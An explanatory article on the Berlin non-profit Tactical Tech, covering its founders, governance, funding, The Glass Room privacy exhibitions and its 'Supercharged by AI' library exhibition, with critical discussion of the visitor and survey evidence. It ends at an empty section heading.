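# Tactical Tech's founders and their public work on data, technology and AI

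## The organisation and the two people who lead it

Tactical Tech (the Tactical Technology Collective) is a Berlin-based non-profit that teaches people how digital technology affects their rights, their politics and the environment. Stephanie Hankey and Marek Tuszynski founded it in 2003 and still run it. Its best-known work is The Glass Room, an exhibition on personal data set up to look like a technology shop. It now also makes exhibitions and teaching material about artificial intelligence. For most of its first decade, it worked for activists. It put free software on CDs for human rights groups, wrote security manuals for people under surveillance, and ran camps where programmers and campaigners spent a week or so teaching one another.

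### The founders

Hankey is a designer and technologist. She holds degrees in the history of design from Manchester Metropolitan University and in computer-related design from the Royal College of Art in London, according to Tactical Tech's *Stephanie Hankey* (2019), a profile since updated. Early on she edited a youth magazine and worked as a creative director and producer for multimedia companies in London, but she came to doubt that this work helped social causes. She then helped set up a programme on technology for civil society at the Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation, according to Ashoka's *Stephanie Hankey* (2013), a profile by the network of social entrepreneurs that made her a fellow that year. After five years of watching non-profits struggle with technology, she concluded that the field they needed to support them did not exist.

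Tuszynski is an artist, curator and filmmaker. According to Tactical Tech's *Marek Tuszynski* (2023), he worked in the 1990s for a foundation in Poland, where he oversaw the development of the internet for education, medicine and marginalised communities. He also co-founded one organisation for the reuse of electronics and another that documented contemporary art in post-communist countries. In an interview on Mozilla's blog, *Marek Tuszynski reflects on curating thought-provoking experiences*, he said he helped found Tactical Tech mostly out of excitement. He had grown up in Eastern Europe, where new technology reached people late and only if the censors allowed it, and had since worked in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. He thought open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, gave people more freedom. He said the story has since "turned kind of dark".

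The two also write, teach and curate together. They co-wrote *Efficiency and Madness*, an essay on using data to fix social and political problems, and regularly teach at European art and design schools, according to the Onassis Foundation's *Tactical Tech*, published when the Greek foundation hosted them as artists in residence. This background partly explains why an organisation that began with software came to make exhibitions.

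### Free software and security for activists

The first camp, Summer Source, took place in Croatia in September 2003. According to Tactical Tech's *Timeline*, 80 participants and facilitators from 34 countries spent eight days on how civil society groups could use free and open-source software. Camps in Namibia, India, Uganda and Indonesia followed between 2004 and 2007, and the last two drew 130 people each. Ganesh and Hankey (2015) later described the organisation as working against the "Microsoft model", in which users paid a company for proprietary software that ran on a fixed computer connected by cable. Ganesh was Tactical Tech's director of applied research when they wrote this.

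NGO-in-a-Box, also begun in 2003, served groups that could not come to a camp. It was a box of CDs with the programs a non-profit needed day to day, so an office could install them without downloading anything. It grew into a series of four toolkits. Tactical Tech made the 2005 security edition with Front Line Defenders, an organisation that protects human rights defenders. That edition added guides to digital security and privacy. More than 2,000 copies went out to over 45 countries.

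After about 2006, Tactical Tech's focus moved from which software a group should install to what the group should do with its information. It called this information activism, which meant collecting evidence, turning it into maps, pictures or stories, and using these in a campaign. In 2009 it ran a seven-day camp on the subject in India with the non-profit Aspiration. The camp led to the film *10 Tactics for Turning Information into Action*, which documents how rights advocates draw attention to a cause. Participants took the film home, and Tactical Tech's *The History* puts the number of screenings at 220. The film is available in 25 languages. According to Ashoka, an NGO in Mexico adapted the accompanying toolkit and used it to train more than 2,000 NGOs and activists in Latin America. Tactical Tech did not have the staff to do this itself, and it published everything under open licences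 to let other groups adapt its work.

Security in-a-Box, from the same year, covered the same subject as the 2005 security edition and was also made with Front Line Defenders. It gave general advice and included a "Hands-on" guide to installing and configuring each recommended program. In 2013 Tactical Tech began to publish versions for particular groups, including LGBTI communities in the Middle East and North Africa and environmental campaigners in sub-Saharan Africa, because it reasoned that different people face different threats.

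Ashoka's profile of Hankey cites two independent evaluations, from 2012 and 2013, which found that all the organisations offering training in the sector relied on Security in-a-Box. This is the best evidence of reach for any of the early work, though it is second-hand and the profile is meant to present Hankey favourably. Tactical Tech's own timeline may well count one group of people twice, since it credits both the 2005 toolkit and the 2009 one with training over 800 NGO members.

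### From activists to the general public

Me and My Shadow, a website that Tactical Tech's timeline dates to 2012, was the organisation's first large project for people who were not activists. A "digital shadow" is the trail of information a person leaves when using the internet and a mobile phone. The site let visitors explore their own and gave them tips for making it smaller. *Tactical Tech*, a short description by the British innovation foundation Nesta, emphasises play, with users trying things out on their devices, looking deeper into the settings and following simple techniques. In an interview for Factory Berlin's *Tactical Tech* (2016), Hankey said that people had probably gone past the point of controlling or understanding where their data was, but could still reduce the amount.

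In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by the American and British intelligence agencies, and the press looked for advice to give its readers. Tactical Tech's *How to disappear* noted at the time that the Guardian had featured Me and My Shadow and the Economist had interviewed Hankey. Demand from activists rose too. Ganesh and Hankey reported that the organisation's online security toolkit had 417,000 users in 2012 and 2.5 million by the end of 2014.

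The leaks also undermined Tactical Tech's advice that activists pick safer tools. The article by Ganesh and Hankey gives the clearest explanation of why the organisation changed course. Training one activist at a time could not overcome the limits of this advice. Even a careful person controls only part of the information about them. They share some of it knowingly, but other parties generate some, and some arises from their connections to other people online. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when and how often. Privacy tools such as Tor, which conceals where a user is connecting from, are hard for many people to install, and using them can itself attract the attention of an intelligence agency.

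Ganesh and Hankey compared the problem to climate change. They likened changing one's privacy settings to switching off the lights, and conceded that even in aggregate such steps would have no noticeable effect on the system. Governments and companies would eventually have to act, but Ganesh and Hankey did not expect them to do so soon. A large number of people choosing different services might bring about that action, because it would create a market for alternatives and put pressure on regulators. On this view, an organisation that wants to change how companies treat data has to reach far beyond activists, because the general public matters for its numbers.

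Ganesh and Hankey acknowledged a weakness in the argument. The argument depends on many people changing their habits, and they observed that very few really want to. They could point to the environmental movement as a precedent, but not yet to anything comparable for privacy.

They also thought that people lacked a workable picture of what happens to their data. Trainers in Tactical Tech's workshops had to explain that the internet does not run on a cloud in the sky, and they used moving visualisations to show the data that a phone gives off as its owner walks through a building or a city. In December 2014 Tactical Tech launched Trackography, an interactive map that showed which outside companies track what people read on media websites in more than 30 countries. In 2016 Hankey and Tuszynski put displays of this kind in *Nervous Systems*, an exhibition at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt in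 Berlin, part of which became The Glass Room.

Stalder (2018), in *Working with the Paradoxes of Technology, Interview with Marek Tuszynski*, described how Tactical Tech had started by training human rights defenders and social justice activists but now also informed the average user, mainly through exhibitions, workshops and free materials. Hankey told Factory Berlin that the mission had stayed much the same and only the strategy had shifted. The method was practical from the start, but the intended audience changed more than this suggests. In a mission statement from around 2010, Tactical Tech aimed to advance the skills, tools and techniques of rights advocates and did not mention the general public.

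### Who runs it now

Tactical Tech is legally a Dutch *stichting*, a foundation without members or owners. It also has a German non-profit company, a gGmbH. The Dutch side goes back to the organisation's beginnings in a former hairdresser's in Amsterdam. It settled in Berlin in 2012, after years of informal offices from Amman to Bangalore.

Tactical Tech has two boards, as Dutch law allows, and its *Imprint* sets out how they divide the work. A supervisory board of five to seven unpaid members approves the strategy, the budget and the annual accounts. It can appoint, suspend and dismiss the managers, and it decides what the executive director earns. It oversees a management board of two, Hankey and Tuszynski, who are also unpaid. The management board delegates the daily running of the organisation to the executive director.

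That post belongs to the founders too. Tactical Tech's *Our team* gives each of them the title of co-founder and executive director, and a job advertisement from June 2026 speaks of "Co-Executive Directors". Nicholas Crockford is deputy director and looks after fundraising, partnerships and communications. The supervisory board has five members:

- André Wilkens, the chair, who directs the European Cultural Foundation in Amsterdam
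- Andrea Joras, a former chief executive with a background in international cooperation
- Janet Dalziell, a consultant who was People and Culture Director at Greenpeace International until 2019
- Jonathan Landgrebe, who heads the German publisher Suhrkamp
- Ravi Agarwal, who has worked on waste policy and regulation

The founders report directly to the supervisory board as both managers and executives. This arrangement is fairly common in small organisations whose founders have stayed, but it means that outside control is left to five volunteers who meet twice a year and depend on the founders for much of their information.

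### Size and money

In the summer of 2026 Tactical Tech had a team of around 15 and an annual turnover of €1.5–2 million, according to its notice *NEW Members of the Board*, which had a closing date of 2 July. In 2013 Ashoka put the budget at about €1.4 million and the team at 30, but the team figure included consultants and interns, so the staff has not necessarily halved. Financially, the organisation has grown little in thirteen years, and even less after adjusting for inflation.

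Its claimed reach has hardly changed either. The 2026 notice puts it at over two million people a year. About a decade earlier, Tactical Tech's *What we do* listed 2,000 activists supported directly and another two million people reached through toolkits, films and websites. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how Tactical Tech counted, which matters because visiting a web page is very different from attending a week of training.

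Tactical Tech's *Annual Report 2024* lists seven funders and supporters: the European Union, the Swedish government's aid agency Sida, the Goethe-Institut, the European Media and Information Fund, the German and Swedish postcode lotteries (the Swedish one through its foundation), and Proton, a company that sells encrypted email. It doesn't give amounts, so the list doesn't show how much the budget depends on any one of them. In 2023, a charity fundraiser organised by Proton brought in $70,000, and the privacy-focused search company DuckDuckGo also donated. Both firms stand to gain when people worry about their data, though $70,000 is small compared with Tactical Tech's turnover.

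In 2010 Tactical Tech set up Tactical Studios, an agency that designed campaigns for paying clients such as Oxfam and Transparency International, partly as an alternative to relying on grants.

### Recruitment and strategy in 2026

Tactical Tech is again looking for other sources of income. In its June notice, it sought three new supervisory board members as it entered what it called a new strategic period. One is to be treasurer. Another should know about fundraising, earned income and other ways to diversify funding. The third should work on technology, politics and society and offer "independent judgement and constructive challenge". The board has five members and a maximum of seven, so it cannot add three more unless somebody leaves or the rules change.

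At the same time the organisation advertised for an operations director to manage finance, staff and legal matters under the two founders. The duties in Tactical Tech's *Operations Director position* (2026) include budgets for EU grants with several partners, the annual audit and help registering new legal entities. This is a lot of administration for a team of 15, and much of it comes with the kind of funding Tactical Tech relies on.

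Both notices put AI first. In its report for 2024, the organisation had listed "demystifying AI" as one of six areas of work, next to elections, investigative journalism, young people's digital skills, climate and disinformation. By June 2026 it said its work as a whole was about "the challenges of AI and digital acceleration". It wants to help NGOs, journalists and other media professionals, young people and the wider public develop critical AI literacy, the ability to use and judge AI systems and to ask who builds and profits from them, what assumptions they carry and whether to use them at all.

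The founders had turned to AI earlier. They spent their Onassis residency, which began in 2020, on a programme called "Geographies of AI". Tuszynski has since co-written *Chimeras*, a book that critically examines the ideas of "artificiality" and "intelligence". Hankey leads Tactical Tech's Climate and AI Initiative, according to *Stephanie Hankey*, a profile by BEDA, the European association of design organisations. She has also been writing a book on climate and AI with Adrienne Russell.

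## The Glass Room: an exhibition on data that looks like a shop

The Glass Room began as The White Room, Tactical Tech's part of "Nervous Systems", a 2016 Berlin exhibition on how states and companies measure people. The founders curated "Nervous Systems" with Anselm Franke of the host museum. The White Room was a mock showroom with an "Ingenious Bar", where staff took visitors through everyday devices three days a week and explained who owned the data on them, according to Tactical Tech's *Exhibits at The White Room Berlin*. Exhibits included metronomes that make a fitness tracker count steps nobody has taken, and a toy panda full of shredded Snowden documents. Attendance was nearly 10,000, according to Tactical Tech's *The White Room Berlin*.

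Mark Surman, executive director of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said in Digital Trends' *You have zero privacy thanks to tech* that he and his colleagues wandered into The White Room by chance while in Berlin for a retreat that March. He had come to think that the internet needed a consumer movement. By the end of November, Mozilla and Tactical Tech had opened The Glass Room in a gallery in downtown Manhattan, at the height of the Christmas shopping season. Tactical Tech had hoped for 3,000 visitors. Nearly 10,000 came in about three weeks, according to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room New York*, and the organisers added a weekend.

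The Glass Room then opened on London's Charing Cross Road in the autumn of 2017. It drew nearly 19,000 visitors in 19 days, including over 1,800 on a single Saturday, according to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room London*. In October 2019 Mozilla and Tactical Tech took over a 28,000-square-foot former shop on San Francisco's Market Street, opposite a shopping centre. According to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room San Francisco* (2019), more than 20,000 people came, and this time the organisers also wanted to reach the designers and developers who build the technology.

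Mozilla produced the exhibitions and Tactical Tech curated them. Alistair Alexander, who led the project for Tactical Tech, wrote afterwards that a small non-profit could not have paid for prime retail space and billboards without help, and that Mozilla left his team free to develop the idea. 1Password, which sells a password manager, also supported the San Francisco exhibition. Friend (2019), in *1Password and Mozilla at The Glass Room exhibition*, presented this support as coming from a shared belief in privacy.

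These sponsors had something to gain. Mozilla's Firefox competes with browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, all targets of the exhibits, and visitors who had just leafed through millions of leaked passwords were good prospects for a password manager. But Mozilla seems to have stayed out of the way. *The Glass Room*, Alphr's review of the London exhibition, described Mozilla's presence as "mercifully backgrounded".

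### How a visit works

In WNYC's *There's No Escaping Big Data in 'The Glass Room'*, Tuszynski said the exhibition was disguised as a shop because "people immediately withdraw" when somebody brings up privacy or surveillance, which they find boring, inaccessible or too technical. Hankey told Digital Trends that she wanted people to have "a moment of confusion" about where they were when they came in. In the Goethe-Institut's *Lessons to learn*, she described borrowing the look that companies use to sell desirable technology and subverting it to talk about what is wrong with technology. Alexander said a shop attracts people whom an art exhibition might put off. He reported that most visitors were passers-by or had heard about the exhibition by word of mouth.

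From the street, the New York version looked like a shop selling tablets and fitness trackers. At the opening party, according to Motherboard's *Enter the Glass Room Where Privacy Goes to Die*, antennas in the window logged every Wi-Fi device that passed, and a large screen inside showed the devices moving around the room. The objects stood in a neat grid on white, chest-high tables. None was for sale, and each was an artwork, a piece of research or a real product sold by another company.

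For Smell Dating, the artist Tega Brain had 100 people wear a T-shirt for three days, then cut up the shirts so that others could choose a date by scent. A glass bubble held a scale model of the home of Mark Zuckerberg, who had bought four more houses around it for privacy. The real products included a service that reconstructs a face from DNA and a wearable device that employers use to track staff during working hours. In London, Alphr's reviewer found the real projects more unsettling than the playful art, and singled out a sensor for monitoring elderly relatives. Tactical Tech had put the sensor under "Big Mother", its heading for surveillance that governments and companies present as care.

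The Ingeniuses, whose name is a joke on the "Geniuses" in Apple's shops, explained the exhibits to visitors, gave advice and ran free workshops with titles like "DeGooglize your Life". Tactical Tech recruited them locally and trained them for four days, and many had no background in technology or privacy. Alexander thought they were perhaps the most important part of the exhibition, because visitors always had someone to talk to.

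The last stop was the Data Detox Bar, where the Ingeniuses helped people trace their own data, suggested alternative apps and gave them a Data Detox Kit to take home, with small tasks for each of eight days. Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room*, a page on the kit's website, traces the idea to visitors who asked what they could do after seeing the exhibition. Since Tactical Tech had the kit ready for New York, those visitors had probably seen it in Berlin. The kit now has over 30 guides, on subjects from security to misinformation and the environment, and is available in more than 45 languages.

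### The map of Alphabet and the LinkedIn passwords

The map of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered a table with nails and coloured thread. Tactical Tech made it with the designers La Loma, and Tuszynski (2023) described the process in *Adventures in Mapping Digital Empires*. The team first listed about 180 companies that Google had bought since 1998 and about 400 it had invested in. For Berlin they turned the list into a three-dimensional timeline, with a bar for each deal. Tuszynski thought this failed to convey the scale and kept viewers at a distance, so they started again for New York. Each nail stood for one deal, a circle around it showed the money involved, and the colour of the thread showed the line of business. In the middle, the thread spelled out "We know where you are", a remark by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

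The data was poor because companies do not have to report the details of their acquisitions and investments, and press reports contradicted one another. Investments were harder to trace than purchases. Where two figures for a deal conflicted, the team used the average and told visitors so. The sizes of the circles are therefore rough, but this barely affects the main point, which is the number and variety of businesses Google had a stake in.

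A bigger difficulty is that the map is good evidence of Google's financial reach but much weaker evidence of what Google knows about anyone. Tactical Tech's *The Alphabet Empire*, the text that went with the map, moves from the list of companies to Alphabet's "unprecedented insights into our habits, actions and thoughts". It describes the genetic testing firm 23andMe as an expansion of Google's services to the body, but Google was only an investor there, and owning shares in a company does not give the investor its customers' data.

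Tactical Tech's count of companies was probably too low. In *Google's Hidden Empire*, Blankertz and two co-authors (2025) found more than 6,000 companies that Google had acquired, supported or invested in. They counted nine years later and included "supported" companies, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

Tuszynski doubted that the number of deals would impress anyone in Silicon Valley, so for San Francisco the team instead showed how much people depend on Google. They stacked ten rotating discs, one for each service with at least a billion users, above a crowd of tiny plastic people, each representing ten million internet users. An outer ring listed 250 Google products and services. Visitors loved turning the discs and kept breaking off the plastic people, so Tuszynski came in early every day to glue them back on.

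To use the password books, visitors only had to remember their own password. In 2012 hackers stole LinkedIn's user database, and part of the decrypted password list later appeared online. In *Forgot your password?*, the artist Aram Bartholl (2013) printed 4.7 million of these passwords in alphabetical order, in eight hardback volumes, and invited visitors to look up theirs. Kotaku Australia's *4.7 Million Stolen Passwords, Turned Into Fancy Books* pointed out that the books contain no names or other identifying details. In *Here's what millions of leaked passwords look like*, the journalist Bob Sullivan (2017) reported from New York that every few minutes somebody exclaimed on finding their password in print.

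Sullivan also wrote, wrongly, that the books held every password stolen from LinkedIn. By then the breach was known to be far larger than it first seemed. *Hackers Selling 117 Million LinkedIn Passwords* (Barracca, 2016) put it at 117 million passwords. The books hold about 4% of that number, so LinkedIn users who didn't find their password in them couldn't assume it was safe. A match didn't prove that a visitor's own account was in the leak, because many people choose the same password, but it did show that hackers had the password on a list, which is reason enough to change it.

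### Editions that others can host

A large exhibition in a shopping street is expensive and closes after three weeks, so in 2017 Tactical Tech made a portable edition from posters and cardboard versions of some of the objects. It tested this edition at about ten events in Europe. Alexander wrote that it cost a fraction of the full exhibition. The map of Alphabet became a connect-the-dots poster for visitors to fill in. At Manchester Metropolitan University, academics and people from industry set up the portable edition and handed out detox booklets, according to Northern Quota's *People urged to undergo a 'data detox'*.

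This became the Community Edition. Two librarians brought it to Tufts University in Massachusetts, and Ginn Library's *Glass Room Exhibit Critically Examines Surveillance Culture* lists the posters, colour-by-number display and copies of the Data Detox Kit they put out. The posters covered companies such as Alphabet and Facebook and how much data a person gives away in a day. Another version, The Glass Room Plus, is for big cultural events in Europe and has 15 art objects, a Data Detox Bar and training for a team of Ingeniuses.

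The Misinformation Edition is about how social media and the web have changed how people read and react to information. It consists of posters, animations and interactive apps, and anyone can also view it online. The partners on its website include the European Commission, Save the Children Italy and the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). The first translations were into Italian, German, Spanish and French. The edition now exists in 30 languages, according to Tactical Tech's project page, *The Glass Room*.

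Partners do much of this work. ForSet, a company in Tbilisi, translated the Misinformation Edition into Georgian, showed it at a data festival with over 600 attendees, and then used the translation for an event at the national parliamentary library. In Zambia, a group called Development Three Sixty combined exhibitions with theatre performances and meetings with policymakers.

Tuszynski explained the reasoning to Maria Exner in *We talk about AI as if it were a divine gift*. A team of about 20 in Berlin cannot reach many people, but libraries, schools and community centres are already there and will remain, and their visitors expect them to understand technology. Hankey gave the example of a library in Sweden, which Tactical Tech equipped and whose staff it trained. The library then passed on what it had learned to 60 others. She did not name the library or describe what the 60 did afterwards.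 If even half of them put on an exhibition, that is more than Tactical Tech could have managed with its own staff, but the example is much less impressive if they only sent someone to a single training day.

Tuszynski told Exner that all the materials were "creative commons and open source". The licence in Tactical Tech's *About The Glass Room* is stricter than this suggests, because it rules out commercial use and altered versions ("derivatives"). A library may copy and show the material, but it needs Tactical Tech's permission to publish its own adaptation. Tactical Tech encourages partners to adapt and translate the material, so getting permission may be a formality in practice.

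### How many people came

Tactical Tech's totals are hard to reconcile. The Goethe-Institut interview, from after December 2020, gives more than 168,000 visitors for all versions together. *About the Glass Room* counts 471 events in 61 countries, and *The Glass Room postcards* (2019) adds that they attracted more than 352,000 visitors. The postcards date from 2019, but the visitor figure must be more recent, since it is over twice the one in the interview. In January 2023 Tuszynski gave almost the same numbers for the previous two years alone, which contradicts *About the Glass Room*, where they are the total since 2016.

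The latest figures also conflict. On the exhibition's homepage, Tactical Tech claims more than 600,000 visitors and 700 events in 73 countries. Its project page lists 813 events but only 480,000 people.

The four big exhibitions account for about 59,000 visitors, or a tenth of the highest total. Nearly everyone else saw a version hosted by others, in places from schools to metro stations. Tactical Tech does not explain how it counts visitors, just as it does not explain its figure for overall reach, and the count may include commuters who only glanced at a poster.

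### What visitors took away

Press coverage was extensive and mostly warm, but several writers came away more frightened than informed. Motherboard's reporter found it hard not to feel overwhelmed. A CNET journalist, whose piece MacSurfer excerpted as *You won't feel secure about digital privacy*, found the New York exhibition "paranoia-inducing". *Nervous Systems @ HKW reviewed* (2016) called the Berlin show "pretty didactic" but said it made the subject accessible to the average person.

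Tuszynski was aware of this danger, and told Alphr during the London run that it was very important not to "end up terrifying people" and that visitors should still feel they had the power to do something. The Data Detox Kit was the main answer to this, and at least some sceptics were willing to try it. The CNET journalist took one back to the office. In *Are you ready for Data Detox?*, the BBC's Smith Galer (2017) was dubious at first because she thought it was a guide to logging off, which her job made impossible, but she found it was more about exploring and tidying up one's digital life. Students at the University of British Columbia completed all eight days for Digital Tattoo, and by the last day they were worried about how to keep the new habits going, a problem that such a short programme leaves to the user. There is a separate dispute about whether it should be the user's problem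 at all.

Visitors in New York and London also filled in over 840 feedback cards. Alexander chose two examples, one from a visitor who wanted to "move away from Google" and another from one who felt "healthily paranoid". If each visitor wrote only one card, about 3% of visitors left one. The cards record only what people intended to do when they left.

Hankey has described better evidence. She told Exner that Tactical Tech surveyed visitors to the large exhibitions straight after their visit and again six months later. By her account, they had installed different apps and had "measurably changed their attitude towards technology". This is the right kind of study because it checks whether the effect lasts. But there appears to be no published report of it, and Hankey did not say how many people took part or what share answered the second survey. The response rate matters a great deal because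 people who reply to a survey about an exhibition six months later are likely to be the ones it impressed.

Even a high response rate would not show what caused the change. Before the six months were up for visitors to the November 2017 London exhibition, the press revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Hankey said in Mozilla's *Firefox and Tactical Tech Bring The Glass Room to San Francisco* (2019) that the overall mood among users had shifted since the first exhibitions. To separate the effect of a visit from that shift, Tactical Tech would have needed to survey similar people who never went.

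## Exhibitions about AI in libraries and schools

"Supercharged by AI" seems to be the only Tactical Tech exhibition with published survey answers from visitors before and after they saw it. It is a portable exhibition on how AI makes scams, harassment and other familiar online harms cheaper and easier to carry out. Tactical Tech led the project and designed the exhibition with DensityDesign Lab, an information visualisation group at the Politecnico di Milano. IFLA recruited the libraries, and the European Media and Information Fund funded the project. The project ran from December 2023 to May 2025, but the first libraries did not put up its posters until November 2024.

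The ten countries were Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. *Supercharged by AI*, Politecnico di Milano's page of venues and dates, lists hosts including a patients' library in Aviano, a church library in Naples, the Estonian Aviation Academy and five Portuguese secondary schools. Each library could print the material itself. In Italy, libraries saved money and paper by shipping used sets on to the next town.

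### The four themes

According to IFLA's evaluation of the project, *Libraries at the Frontline of Equitable AI Literacy* (2025), the partners planned to cover synthetic media (text, images, sound or video generated by AI), online harassment, scams and online radicalisation. The finished exhibition follows this plan loosely. In *Supercharged by AI* (2025), the designers' own account, Aversa, Mauri and colleagues describe one poster each on harassment, scams and political influence, and two books on stereotypes in AI-generated images. Radicalisation seems to have become part of the broader subject of political influence, where the designers worry that campaigns can profile people and tailor messages to each of them automatically. On scams, they point to synthetic voices and to bots that deliver the fraud without a human caller.

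For the harassment poster, the designers collected 177 personal accounts from Reddit and kept 114. Each account is a point in a network, and its position depends on which of fourteen forms of harassment it involves. The text appears in three overlapping colours: cyan for the platform where the harassment happened, yellow for the relationship between victim and harasser, and magenta for the likely motive. Visitors point a phone at the poster, and a web app filters the colours so they can read one layer at a time. One cluster of accounts is about grooming, in which adults coerce minors into exploitative contact. Most of the incidents in this cluster happened on gaming platforms.

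Aversa and colleagues concede that, when they developed the project, AI played "only a limited direct role" in online harassment. They included the subject because deepfakes had already contributed to severe abuse, such as sexual blackmail, and had shaped how the public saw the problem. The poster can teach visitors a good deal about harassment, but it is weak support for the exhibition's title.

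### The book of families

The two books, called "Stereotype Machines", show how an image model depicts families and workers from each participating country. The designers used Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. For the first book, they prompted it to generate a family and changed only the nationality. The prompt didn't specify the number of people, their ages, clothes or surroundings, so the model filled these in from patterns in its training images and captions. The designers made 40 images per country, discarded the four with the worst distortions, such as overlapping limbs, and arranged the other 36 in a grid.

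Visitors first look through the grids without knowing which country is which, so their guesses reveal their own stereotypes as well as the model's. They then see the labels and go through the pictures again. Transparent pages separate the heads, bodies, objects and backgrounds, so visitors can compare one element at a time, such as the rooms in which Greek and Italian families supposedly live.

This is probably the best idea in the exhibition. Visitors need no technical knowledge to judge a picture of a family from their own country. The 36 images made from the same prompt show what the model tends to depict, whereas a single odd image could be chance.

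IFLA reports, without giving numbers, that some visitors identified with the pictures of their country, many did not find them accurate, and some were offended. It concludes that the models "reproduced and amplified" assumptions about how different groups look and behave. It is easy to accept that the models reproduced these assumptions. Showing that they amplified them would require comparing the 36 families with real ones, for example by checking the number of children against census figures, and the partners have not published such a comparison.

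A visitor's discomfort is also a poor measure of bias, because some stereotypes are flattering. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss and Ugandan evaluators judged AI-generated images of their own countries. The Ugandans worried that the stereotypes would put off tourists and hurt the economy. The Swiss also noticed stereotypes but expected no such harm, since the images matched the idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. A Swiss edition of the families book might therefore be full of clichés without offending anyone.

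The books also show the output of only one image model from one point in time. Aversa and colleagues chose a model they could run on their own machine because its settings would stay the same. They can therefore add a country later using the same model and settings, and they have had requests to do so. However, visitors learn little about the newer image tools they may be using themselves.

### What the surveys found

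The project exceeded its target of 50 exhibitions. IFLA counts 63, with 31,146 visitors, or about 490 each. The library networks' coordinators estimated the visitor figure. The 26 optional workshops had 658 participants. The workshop figures are approximate at best, because IFLA also puts attendance at 25 to 58 people per workshop, and 26 workshops with at least 25 people each, including one with 58, would have had at least 683 participants. Aversa and colleagues count 61 exhibitions, including 18 in Italy, where IFLA counts 16.

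DensityDesign ran the visitor survey through a QR code on the exhibition materials and collected 1,508 first responses and 783 follow-ups. If every first response came from a different person, about 5% of visitors took part.

| Subject | First survey | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Most people rated their familiarity as moderate or good. Most thought AI could power fake accounts, cloned voices and generated messages, but saw little connection with robocalls or fake discounts. | People felt more confident and linked AI to more kinds of scam. |
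| Harassment | Most rated their familiarity as moderate or good and answered most questions correctly. A large majority wrongly thought family members were unlikely to be harassers. | Results were much the same. More people knew that relatives can be harassers, but some felt less confident. |
| Image models | 27% rated their knowledge as limited or very limited. Most were neutral on whether the images can be biased. | Fewer felt they knew little, and more agreed that the images can be biased. Many stayed neutral. |
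| AI and voters | 28% were unaware that AI can influence voters' choices, and 32% were neither aware nor unaware. | Awareness rose sharply. |

IFLA considers the last of these the clearest success. At the start, only about 40% of people said they were aware. But even afterwards, many thought it very unlikely that an AI simulating a human conversation would call them, and even less likely that AI could get them to donate money.

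Respondents' continued neutrality about image bias is more surprising, since two of the exhibition's main objects were about it. Perhaps many respondents never opened the books, or looked at the pictures and found them reasonable. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

IFLA attributes the drop in confidence about harassment to people realising they had misunderstood something. If so, the drop is a good sign, but it could also have occurred because a somewhat different group of people answered the second time.

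### How far to trust the results

There were about half as many follow-up responses as first responses, and IFLA does not indicate that anyone matched each person's two questionnaires. As with The Glass Room's six-month survey, the most enthusiastic visitors were probably the most likely to reply. Response rates also varied by question. The charts show at most 500 answers to each question in the first survey and at most 300 to most questions in the second. IFLA presents nearly all the follow-up results in charts without percentages, so it is hard to say how large even the clearest gain was.

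Most of the questions also asked people to rate themselves. The one on voters asked how aware they were of "AI's ability" to influence political choices, a wording that assumes AI has this ability. Anyone who had just read a poster on the subject would be inclined to tick "aware". The answers show that visitors took in the message, but not that they could recognise such influence or judge how strong it is. The question about family members is better evidence, because it has a correct answer and more people got it right afterwards.

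None of the questions IFLA describes required visitors to tell a real picture or voice from a synthetic one, so its conclusion that participants left better able to "critically evaluate digital content" goes well beyond its evidence. Visitors were also not tested on radicalisation, one of the four planned themes.

The survey also had no comparison group, although many librarians said the news was full of AI at the time. The Italian libraries took turns hosting the posters between November 2024 and June 2025, so the organisers could easily have given the same questionnaire to people at libraries still waiting for the exhibition.

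The respondents were mostly young, and many were still at school, so the results provide little evidence about adults. The evaluation was not independent either. IFLA's *Information Literacy Section Newsletter* (2025) identifies its contact for the report, Maria de Brasdefer, as a policy and advocacy officer at IFLA, and DensityDesign surveyed visitors to an exhibition it had helped to design. The figures may still be accurate, but both organisations had reasons to interpret them favourably.

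On this evidence, the exhibition probably taught some visitors a few facts, at least for a while, but it is unknown whether they became harder to deceive. Publishing a baseline is still an improvement on The Glass Room.

### Teenagers tired of warnings

IFLA also surveyed the librarians and received one reply for each exhibition. Most felt prepared to discuss the themes with the public, but 21% felt only partially prepared and 7% unprepared. Many used generative AI every day but could not say whether they had come across synthetic media, because they doubted they could recognise it.

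Teenagers and young adults made up most of the audience. Many of the teenagers had already attended workshops or talks on AI safety. According to IFLA, this had made some of them sceptical that AI could do serious damage, and facilitators found it harder to draw them into conversation. One youth group in Paterna del Campo, Spain, said that AI's influence on politics did not affect them because they could not vote yet, but the librarian there suspected that the real reason was distrust of politics.

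These are librarians' impressions, and IFLA doesn't say how many shared them. They should still worry an organisation that makes so much material for teenagers. If repeated warnings make some young people take the risks less seriously, another exhibition of warnings could fail to help them or even make the problem worse.

The exhibitions may work better when teenagers have a task to do. At the library in Santhià, in northern Italy, high school students worked in pairs to explain the exhibits on video, as if giving a guided tour. Aversa and colleagues had no direct contact with the group and took the video as a sign that the students had understood the material. Elsewhere, students used what they had learned to write brochures for friends and family. But the students in both cases may also have been the keenest ones.

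Fewer people over 60 came, but librarians found them very interested. These visitors said they had few other opportunities to learn about AI, and many had encountered scams or synthetic media. Some preferred to know as little about AI as possible, which IFLA thinks leaves them more vulnerable.

The amount of information was also a problem. Some visitors worried about missing details or not reading everything, and librarians said the material needed trained people to explain it. Relying on good facilitators makes the exhibition harder to reproduce than a self-service set of posters.

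The exhibition has since spread to Ivory Coast, Bolivia, Ireland and Colombia. Other libraries can download the print files, which have been public since November 2024, from Tactical Tech's archive *Supercharged by AI* (2024). University libraries have helped distribute the exhibition, and Grant (2026) presented this collaboration in *Supercharged by AI* at a library conference in Sheffield.

### Other exhibitions and teaching material

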